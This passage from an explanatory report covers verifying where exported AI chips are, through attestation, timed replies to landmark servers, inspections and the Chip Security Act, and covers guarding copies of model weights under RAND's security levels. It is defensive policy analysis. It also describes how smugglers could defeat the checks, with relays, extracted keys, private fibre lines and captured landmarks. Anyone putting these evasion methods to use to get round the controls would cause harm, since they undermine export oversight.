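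A restricted company can also obtain chips through another of the manufacturer's customers. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by Huawei, a Chinese company barred from using TSMC, and found silicon that TSMC had manufactured. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer it had supplied with matching silicon. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, cited government officials in a 2025 report that Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of such silicon. A thief with a stolen chip design could try the same method to have it manufactured, although Huawei did not need to steal a design.

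In response, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging companies new duties to check their customers. They must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer. The November 2026 rule leaves designers from countries to which AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome this presumption. These checks can work because there are few advanced foundries, but foundries, like server makers, can be deceived about their customers.

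### What a perfect registry would catch

A registry that always listed every AI chip's true holder and location would catch diversion. If smugglers took 200 of a Malaysian data centre's 1,000 chips to Shenzhen, the registry would show 200 chips in the wrong place. No existing registry could do this from declarations and labels alone. It would need proof from the chip itself, which is the idea behind the proposed Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software.

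A registry of where chips are and who holds them would not reveal that a company in Shenzhen was remotely renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia, because the chips would still be there with their registered holder. To detect this, someone would also have to record the customers and how much computing power each one uses, and find out who controls those customers.

The registry would not record the theft of a chip design either, because no chips move when a design is copied. If a foundry then made chips from the stolen design and registered them, the entries could be accurate except for the customer's true identity.

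## Verifying which chip is running and where

Smugglers can move a serial-number label to a dummy server, as they allegedly did in the Supermicro case, so an inspector needs evidence that only the chip can produce. The time the chip takes to reply to a request limits how far it can be from the sender.

### A signature instead of a label

The manufacturer builds a private key, a secret number, into each AI chip. The chip can sign messages with it, and anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. Engineers use this for attestation, a signed statement by a chip of its identity and the software it runs. It takes five steps:

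1. The verifier, for instance the manufacturer's server, sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
2. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and records its settings.
3. The chip signs these measurements together with the challenge.
4. The chip sends back the signed reply and a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
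5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's approved values.

The challenge has to be new each time, because otherwise an owner could record a valid reply and play it back after selling the chip. The measurements show whether someone has changed the firmware. An owner might also reinstall an older version with a known flaw. Nvidia's H100 seems to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges it probably not secure enough and suggests new chips could be needed.

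Attestation doesn't show where a chip is. An inspector in Malaysia could send a challenge to a dummy server that forwards it over the internet to the real chip in Shenzhen, and the reply would be valid. To rule this out, the inspector would have to connect directly to the chip or measure how long the reply took.

### What a stolen key would allow

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its private key. Smugglers who did so could run the chip in Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer challenges with the key. Every reply would be genuine and arrive on time.

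How hard it would be to extract a chip's key is uncertain. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia puts the key on the silicon, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler would also have to repeat the work for every chip, and would gain nothing if the process destroyed the chip. A software flaw that exposed keys without opening the chip would be much worse, because smugglers could use it on thousands of chips.

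Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware fingerprint, physical traits that differ between chips of the same model, so that a copied key would be useless. Their method showed promise in small tests, re-identifying up to 100% of the chips, but a registry would need it to work on a much larger scale. If it wrongly rejected one chip in a thousand, a check of 100,000 chips would produce about 100 false alarms.

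### Chip registries

A verifier can identify a responding chip by its signature, but it also needs a registry of all the chips that should respond. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that such a registry might record each chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it is used.

No government keeps a current list of exported American chips and who holds them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips have gone to a buyer over time, not how many the buyer has now. But BIS does require "validated end users", foreign data centres it has approved in advance, to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

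*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Ideally, the registry would include resales between foreign companies, but that would require cooperation from resellers and governments abroad. Registering chips is harder than registering radioactive sources. Nearly every American holder of a strong source has a licence that a regulator can withdraw, while AI chips often reach their users through a chain of server makers, distributors and small resellers in several countries.

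A registry of AI chips is useful only if someone compares it with evidence of where the chips are. Mobile networks can use a registry to block phones that their owners have reported stolen, because each phone sends the network a unique number when it connects. An AI chip doesn't have to join any such network, so a data centre in Shenzhen can run a smuggled chip regardless of its registry entry.

### Measuring distance by delay

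GPS is unreliable for locating chips because satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that imitates them. IAPS therefore prefers locating chips by measuring delay. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals have a maximum speed, so a quick reply can come only from a nearby chip.

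Let *t* be the round-trip time, *p* the time the chip needs to process the challenge, and *v* the speed of the signal. The distance *d* between the chip and the landmark is then at most

*d* ≤ (*v* / 2) × (*t* − *p*).

The formula divides by 2 because the signal travels there and back. If 10 milliseconds remain after subtracting the processing time, and light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip is at most 200 / 2 × 10 = 1,000 kilometres away. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

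The larger figure is the safer bound because a smuggler might use a radio or satellite link that is faster than fibre, but no signal can travel faster than light. The verifier must also set *p* to the shortest time in which the chip could reply, because at light speed, subtracting one millisecond too much makes the bound 150 kilometres too small.

The safer bound also clears fewer honest chips. Fibre, queues and detours all slow internet traffic. In one IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. An honest chip can therefore reply too slowly for the verifier to rule out that it is in a forbidden country. IAPS tried the light-speed bound on real measurements and thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

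A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away. IAPS found that round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

### Several landmarks

Each timed reply places the chip inside a circle around the landmark, and replies to several landmarks place it where the circles overlap. Suppose a company has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometres away and the mainland is farther, so the chip can't be in either place.

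The chip could still be in Bangkok, about 1,200 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. If a second landmark in Jakarta receives a reply in 15 milliseconds, the chip is also within 2,250 kilometres of Jakarta. That rules out Bangkok, which is about 2,300 kilometres from Jakarta.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this method on a rented cloud GPU. The measured times were consistent with the true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations around the world, but not the other two. One of the 169 landmarks that responded had an impossibly short delay, probably because its operator had registered the wrong position for it. The calculation discarded that measurement because it contradicted the others. The test shows that ordinary internet measurements can roughly locate a GPU.

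More elaborate programs estimate the most likely point inside the overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that searches for the position that best fits a set of estimated distances. With many well-placed landmarks, recent programs have had a median error below 10 kilometres, according to IAPS, though errors can reach 1,000 kilometres. An export regulator often needs only proof that the chip isn't in a forbidden country, rather than its precise position.

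Even establishing which country a chip is in is difficult near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, a round trip of two-thirds of a millisecond at light speed. A landmark in Gdańsk would have to receive the chip's reply within that time, after allowing for processing, to show that the chip wasn't in Kaliningrad. Regulators would therefore need more landmarks near restricted countries than in South America or Australia.

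### Relays, fast lines and captured landmarks

A smuggler might put a computer in Kuala Lumpur to relay the landmark's challenge to a chip in Shenzhen. The relay can't answer the challenge itself because it doesn't have the chip's key, and it can't prepare an answer in advance because the next challenge is unpredictable. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres each way, takes at least 17 milliseconds at light speed and 25 in fibre. The relay can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't make the chip seem nearer than the light-speed limit allows.

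Adding delay can still mislead a verifier who tries to estimate a chip's position instead of only ruling places out. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The remedy is a strict time limit for replies, after which the verifier treats the chip's location as unconfirmed.

Smugglers can also use a private line to make a chip seem nearer than it is if the verifier calculates the chip's maximum distance from ordinary internet speeds. IAPS estimates that a dedicated fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which someone with a few hundred chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, could afford. Such a line can't defeat a limit based on the speed of light, but it could defeat a tighter limit that a regulator chose so that more chips in their declared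 locations would pass.

An attacker who controlled a landmark could make it report false times. IAPS cites work showing that an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the calculated position by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks in China would make positions there more precise, but Chinese security services would have physical access to them. The verifier can reduce this risk by putting landmarks just outside restricted countries, though positions inside those countries would then be less precise.

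### Tests and costs

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version of the method for Nvidia's H100, and think delay-based checks could be in use within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave a longer estimate in 2025 of two to four years, with relatively low precision. The estimates may differ because that paper considers agreements between states, whose intelligence agencies could attack the system, whereas a company that wants to keep its export licence has more to lose if it gets caught.

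IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher total, with under $1 million for the firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. Nobody has yet run a worldwide network, so the higher estimate seems safer for planning. Even $12.5 million is about 0.01% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its financial year 2025.

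The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, compared the main methods in September 2026. It found that signals from the chip were the cheapest, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considered them the hardest to evade.

But a chip can answer a challenge only while it is running and connected. Smugglers often divert chips before that, while the chips are in crates, on ships or in warehouses. A delay-based system would detect the diversion only later, when the chip failed to appear at its registered data centre.

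### Inspections and random samples

Inspectors can examine chips that can't answer over the internet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors obtain an inventory and a rack plan in advance, check serial numbers on a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering on labels and test whether the machines work. Inspectors can use a serial number to screen a chip quickly, then run attestation on a chip they have seen powered on. They should also check the identity of whoever receives them. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

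| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | How a holder might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Forged papers |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Dummy servers and moved labels |
| Live video inspection | Medium | A staged room or AI-generated video |
| Demanding the return of random chips | High | A replica or a relabelled chip |
| Timing signed replies | High | A stolen key or a captured landmark |

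In a video inspection, employees can carry a camera through the building while the inspector tells them which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or a generated video.

Another option is to demand that the owner send certain chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country. Data centres already remove faulty chips, and staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs a year. But embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and the owner would lose the use of each chip unless BIS lent a replacement.

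Inspectors don't need to look at every chip to find a large theft. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* chips chosen at random from the registry, the chance of finding at least one missing is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed is almost the same for a data centre with 5,000 chips as for one with 50,000. It rises quickly when fewer chips are missing, to 299 checks for 1% and nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. Random checks are therefore good at detecting a company that diverts whole racks, but poor at detecting someone who takes a few chips.

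The formula assumes that every check is reliable. If a dummy deceives the inspector half the time, detecting that 5% of the chips are missing takes 119 checks, as many as detecting 2.5% with reliable checks. The inspector also has to draw the sample from the registry, because if the company chooses which racks to show, the inspector may find nothing even after a thousand checks.

A missing chip doesn't prove diversion. If a company replaces 0.45% of its chips during a year and forgets to update the registry, a sample of 59 has a 23% chance of including at least one of the replaced chips. Most of the pathogen losses that laboratories reported in 2024 were similar record-keeping errors.

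### Chips that do not answer

A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off, in storage, behind a faulty connection, or in a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security. The owner may also have blocked the software, or the chip may have been smuggled to China. A failure to respond is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling.

A chip's failure to respond is stronger evidence of smuggling when fewer legitimately owned chips fail to respond. Suppose smugglers have taken 100 of 10,000 chips and stopped them all from responding, while 4% of the remaining 9,900 are unresponsive for ordinary reasons. Of the 496 unresponsive chips, 100, or about 20%, are smuggled. If legitimate owners could reduce their failure rate to 1%, about half of the unresponsive chips would be smuggled, and inspectors would waste far fewer visits.

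A pattern of failures can be more informative than a single one. IAPS suggests looking for chips that never report, stop reporting or appear in impossible places, such as the middle of an ocean. A sudden change in a chip's usual response delay can also indicate that it has moved, though a new network route may have the same effect. If a whole rack stops reporting soon after delivery and the owner can't show it to an inspector, a broken connection is an unlikely explanation.

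A smuggler could report a working chip as broken to remove it from the registry. Owners would therefore need a way to account for dead chips, for example by keeping them for inspection or returning them to the manufacturer.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already sends information about chips in customers' data centres to Nvidia's servers. In December 2025 Nvidia described the service as an optional way to monitor GPUs and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026.

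Customers install a program on their servers. It collects data such as temperature, power use and errors, but cannot change the servers' settings, according to Nvidia's technical description. The program's source code is public, so customers can examine what it sends. The service is free.

For attestation, the program collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with its built-in key. Nvidia's servers compare them with reference values from when the firmware was made and return a pass or a fail. Attestation runs daily or whenever the customer asks.

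Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which Hao Global admitted smuggling. Developers have tested a location method on the H100, so the restriction may come from the service rather than the chip. Until Nvidia adds attestation for Hopper, the service has weaker evidence of which Hopper chip is responding.

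The technical description gives much less detail about location. It says customers can group servers by the physical or cloud location in which they enrolled them, but this doesn't independently prove where the servers are. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has separately confirmed that it is developing a location-verification method based on communication delays to its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips.

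On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence service. These companies would have to provide location information for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, which also reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The median estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone is higher, at 140,000.

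TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but hasn't disclosed penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and didn't explain how it would verify locations during audits.

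The requirement will probably work best with established cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A shell company that plans to resell its servers immediately has no reason to install the program. Nvidia could notice the missing chips only if it knew which ones the company had received, and it may not know that if a reseller supplied them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and four House members introduced a companion bill six days later. The original bill required location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days.

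The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) extended the deadline to one year and allowed methods other than location signals. It also required licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

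Representative Bill Huizenga then proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. His version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend methods to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. It covers chips for data centres outside the United States and allows four kinds of verification:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
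- periodic declarations by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

A company could thus comply without any signal from its chips. A careless company could sign a declaration without checking its chips, as a careless holder of radioactive sources can with the January confirmation. The amendment reduces this risk by requiring the company to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

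Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed to do so. This would give Commerce the legal authority to keep a central registry without requiring one.

The reporting duty also changed. The 2025 draft required licence holders to report only credible information that something was wrong, so a chip that stopped responding without explanation might not have counted. Huizenga's version says the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country, so Commerce could leave the duty out. Companies would get reasonable time to check or repair the system before having to report. The duty would catch more diversion, but companies would also report many chips that were only broken.

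The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that by November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, but the White House had not endorsed it. On 4 December, Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, had approved including it in the final bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

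### The dispute over the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, argued in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae.

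Industry groups also want proof that the technology works worldwide before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that companies can't oppose using the technology and then cite its lack of use as evidence against it. The criticism is fair, and Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can collect data from a large number of chips. But most of the published tests involve cooperative owners, and it is still unclear how well the method would withstand determined smugglers. The Act also allows other options, such as audits, so this uncertainty is less of an obstacle, including for data centres without an internet connection.

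Critics also fear a backdoor, a hidden way into the chip. They compare the Act with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that would have let the government read private messages. The Action Fund answers that a timed reply reveals only an approximate location, requires no new hardware and can't switch a chip off. The comparison is therefore weak, though any new software on a chip may contain flaws that an attacker could use.

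The Act states only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that could impair the chip. The Action Fund overstates this when it says the Act forbids kill switches, because a manufacturer could still add one. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

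The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that companies would have to report possible diversions but not surrender customers' data. Huizenga's version would also let Commerce demand chips' locations and users for its own record, even if nothing seemed wrong. Customers could reasonably object to the American government knowing where their chips are, even if nobody can see what the chips compute.

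The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, is more concerned about lost sales. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the group's Mike Flynn argues that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as free of tracking. He would rather give BIS more money and staff. Supporters, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *The Chip Security Act*, reply that verification could increase sales because the United States could allow exports to countries it now considers too risky. Huizenga's version of the bill calls for Commerce to recommend where controls could become more flexible.

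Neither side offers a reliable estimate of the effect on sales. Buyers who need the fastest chips have few alternatives for now, so any loss may be small at first and grow as Chinese chips improve. The amendment allows Commerce to waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness. More funding for BIS would help in either case, because someone has to inspect sites where chips don't respond.

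China's government has repeatedly denounced the Act and two related bills as attempts to use trade and technology as weapons. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Publishing the source code of a location program would let Chinese buyers check what it sends, but wouldn't prove that the chip has no hidden functions. The United States already keeps its best chips from China, so most of the commercial damage would come from losing buyers elsewhere who share Beijing's suspicion.

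## Recording and guarding the copies of model weights

A chip that responds from a rack in Malaysia cannot also be in Shenzhen, but model weights can be in many places at once. The developer makes many lawful copies, and their number and locations change from day to day. A custody record for weights therefore has to cover files, machines and people.

### Where the copies are

Copies of the weights accumulate during training. A large model trains for weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which will fail, so engineers regularly save a snapshot of the weights, known as a checkpoint. A team that saved one every three hours for 90 days would make 720 checkpoints. It would normally delete most of them and keep a few for restarts and research. A checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly as capable as the finished model, so it would be nearly as useful to a thief.

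Researchers then copy the weights to test them, try out variations, and train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Copies from before this training may be more dangerous than the released model because they have not been trained to refuse. Engineers also make compressed versions that store each number with fewer bits and run on fewer chips.

To answer customers, an operator has to load the model's weights into the memory of its chips. A B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a 2.8-terabyte model such as Kimi K3 has to be split across at least 15 of them (2,800 / 192 ≈ 14.6). If an operator uses 16 chips per copy to leave some memory for the calculations, it could run 1,000 complete copies on 16,000 chips. It might free half of the chips for other work at night, when fewer customers are awake, and load the weights again in the morning.

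Some of these machines belong to other companies. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, so the weights have to be on their machines too. RAND (2024), the main reference on securing model weights, distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, serving the public, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. In the last setting, the developer has to rely largely on its customer's records.

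RAND also warns of forgotten copies, such as an old checkpoint or a researcher's temporary copy. It gives examples from other kinds of data. A thief stole a laptop holding personal records of 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and attackers got Uber's user data from a backup that was less secure than the main database.

### What a count of copies can find

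A company can find forgotten copies of its model weights by searching its network for weight files and comparing them with its list of approved copies. The 2009 search at Fort Detrick found unregistered vials in a similar way. Deleting surplus copies makes the rest easier to guard, but the search covers only the company's own machines, so it misses any copy an intruder has stored elsewhere.

Constant lawful copying also makes it hard to notice when a theft happens. Suppose an operator's machines read the whole file from storage 200 times on an ordinary day to load the model. An intruder who reads it once raises the total to 201, which nobody would notice if the total was 188 the day before.

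The company could instead match each read with a machine that had a reason to load the model, much as the registry of radioactive sources matches a sender's report with a receiver's. An unmatched read would give investigators an account, a time and a destination to check, though it wouldn't prove theft, since a server crash during loading could also leave a read unmatched.

### Hashes and signatures

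A hash identifies the exact file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit value for a file of any size, and nobody is known to have found two different files with the same value. If police find a file with the right hash on a suspect's drive, they can be confident that it is the developer's. The developer can give them the hash without handing over the weights.

A hash doesn't show who released a file, so publishers add a signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It works as follows:

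1. The tool computes a hash for each of the files that make up the model.
2. It puts the hashes and file names in a list, the manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and distributes the signature with the model.
4. The recipient's copy of the tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

The check fails if someone has altered a listed file. Publishers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate after the publisher logs in to an existing account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures others have made in their name.

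OpenSSF's tool mainly protects people who download models against tampered files. A developer could also use it for internal custody. The training team would sign the finished weights, and the serving machines would reject any file without a valid signature. When engineers compress the model, they could sign a statement linking the new file's hash to the original's, so that the custody record also covers the compressed version.

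A signature does not prevent copying. If the thief takes the signature along with the model, the stolen copy still passes the check, which might even reassure a buyer. The thief can also discard the signature, because the program that runs the model needs only the weights.

A thief can evade the hash just as easily, because slightly changing one of 2.8 trillion numbers makes the hash completely different while the model behaves as before. Ordinary compression also changes the hash, since it alters nearly all the numbers. The Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 was a compressed version, so a hash of the uncompressed original would not have matched it. To recognise an altered copy, investigators need traits that survive such changes.

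### Access logs

An access log records which account read a file, when, and from which machine. RAND considers this a basic measure that every developer should have. At higher levels of protection, RAND adds automatic alarms for unusual activity and regular review by staff, and eventually hardware that stops intruders from altering the log. Without such hardware, some administrators can edit the records of their own actions, which was a problem the NSA had with Edward Snowden.

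A log covers only the access routes it was set up to record. The storage system may record every request for the weights but have no entry for a technician who removes a drive or a backup program that copies the whole disk. If an intruder reads the weights from the memory of a machine running the model, the log shows only that machine's own authorized request. If an intruder uses a stolen password, the log records the access under the employee's name.

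Developers can make the access log more informative by giving fewer people a reason to read the weight file. RAND points out that most work with weights doesn't require unrestricted access to them. A researcher can send the model test questions or submit a training job that runs on the guarded system. If everyone works through such restricted interfaces, a direct read of the whole file is unusual enough to investigate.

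### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It sorted them into nine groups. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into data or networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting or pressuring people.

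The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, were to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. For example, RAND (2024) put the chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software below 20% for amateurs and above 80% for the most capable states. "Success" here means getting a step closer to the weights, and other barriers may remain. Each estimate is also for a single operation. If an amateur had a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

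Eight of the attack vectors are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attackers but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals could therefore leave these vectors open without noticing.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker classes. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures added |
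|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access control, an access log, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage, restricted interfaces, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
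| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware-protected logs, encryption during use, limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Adding layers of security makes theft less likely if the layers are independent. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But if one administrator's password opens all eight, the attacker needs to get through only one.

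In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer would have a much harder time protecting the weights from its own government.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND also picked out seven measures that companies could introduce within a year, although none was in wide use in 2024. Two directly concern custody: keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and authorising fewer people to use them. The others are restricted interfaces, attacks by outside testers, several layers of defence, insider-threat programmes and confidential computing.

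The number of people with access matters because an intelligence service needs to recruit only one of them. The formula for random inspections of chips also applies here. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of helping a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% for 1,000 people and 3% for 30.

The experts disagreed sharply about cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people are authorised, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or not worth the drawbacks. Restricted interfaces reduce the tradeoff between security and access because they let hundreds of researchers work with a model while only a few can read the file containing its weights.

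Experts disagreed even more about the highest levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers its lists as guidance rather than a standard for certification. A company's level is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and two competent assessors could disagree about it.

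### Know-how without a file

A developer can protect its weights perfectly and still lose the algorithmic insights that a rival needs to train a similar model. In the RAND study of July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the earlier method to these insights and found 44 attack vectors, again in nine groups.

The size of a weight file makes it easier to guard, since it is difficult to move several terabytes unnoticed. An insight is harder to guard because it may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and a visitor may learn it by glancing at a screen. There is no file to hash, and network logs won't record an insight shared in person.

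The study therefore relies mainly on compartmentalisation, giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. It proposes five levels for insights as well. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security, and the third adds formal secrecy classes and separate compartments. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

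Such rules could damage the research they are meant to protect, because researchers often make progress by discussing each other's unfinished work. The study leaves developers to decide which insights justify this damage. The top levels of protection will probably be excessive for most insights, since a competitor may discover the same method independently within months.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

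On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the assessments are right, the two companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. A company just below SL3 may also be vulnerable to theft by its own employees, because SL3 is the first level designed to stop them.

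Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully" at SL3, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She said that to improve, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the law should require the companies to do more.

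Neither company's reply contradicts the rating. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic said advanced state-backed threats required more investment and cooperation between government and industry, while OpenAI called model security a main priority and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to Free Press Journal. That admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous sources, because a company has little to gain by exaggerating its own weaknesses.

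Anthropic has since said that it has so far set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and replaced some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The number of issues fixed is a poor measure of the remaining risk, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of small ones.

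Anthropic also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security around its weights. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company can verify the original date or the delay. It still argues that something was postponed, because Anthropic's October stock-market prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the weights, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Independent evaluators with access to internal systems could settle such questions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports giving them that access, according to ProtoThema.

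### Known leaks

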